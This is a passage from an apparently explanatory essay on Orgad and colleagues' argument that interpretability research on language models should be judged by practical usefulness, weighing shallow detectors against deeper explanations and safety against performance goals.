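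Requiring research to be useful early may also favour shallow methods. A researcher who has to show a benefit within a few months could train a simple detector for one fault, which might work well without anyone learning why the fault occurs. Aghzal and colleagues' fix for the web-browsing model was like this, and a small change to the prompt undid much of it. A deeper explanation might have led to a more robust fix, but could have taken years.

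Orgad and colleagues propose judging a finding by whether it holds for other models and settings, and whether a change aimed at one behaviour leaves others alone. Shallow fixes will often fail these tests. They also argue that practical use makes research more rigorous, because an action that works is evidence that the finding reflects the model and not a quirk of the analysis. This evidence is only partial, since people can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Under their criteria, a detector that works today would still rank above a promising theory that nobody can apply yet.

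Others accept the need for a practical goal but think it should be safety alone, partly because understanding models better could also speed up the development of more powerful ones. Orgad and colleagues prefer to count improvements in both safety and performance. The two are hard to separate in their examples. Removing harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, for instance, could make it both more capable and less likely to cause an accident.

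Practitioners who mainly want better models may doubt that interpretability will ever be worth the effort. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that their methods beat the alternatives, but they reply that the field is young and that the models it studies have existed in their present form for only about five years. This is a reasonable defence of tools for examining the internals of language models, but a weaker one of LIME and SHAP, which date from 2016 and 2017 and gave the fraud analysts no detectable benefit over the model's score alone.
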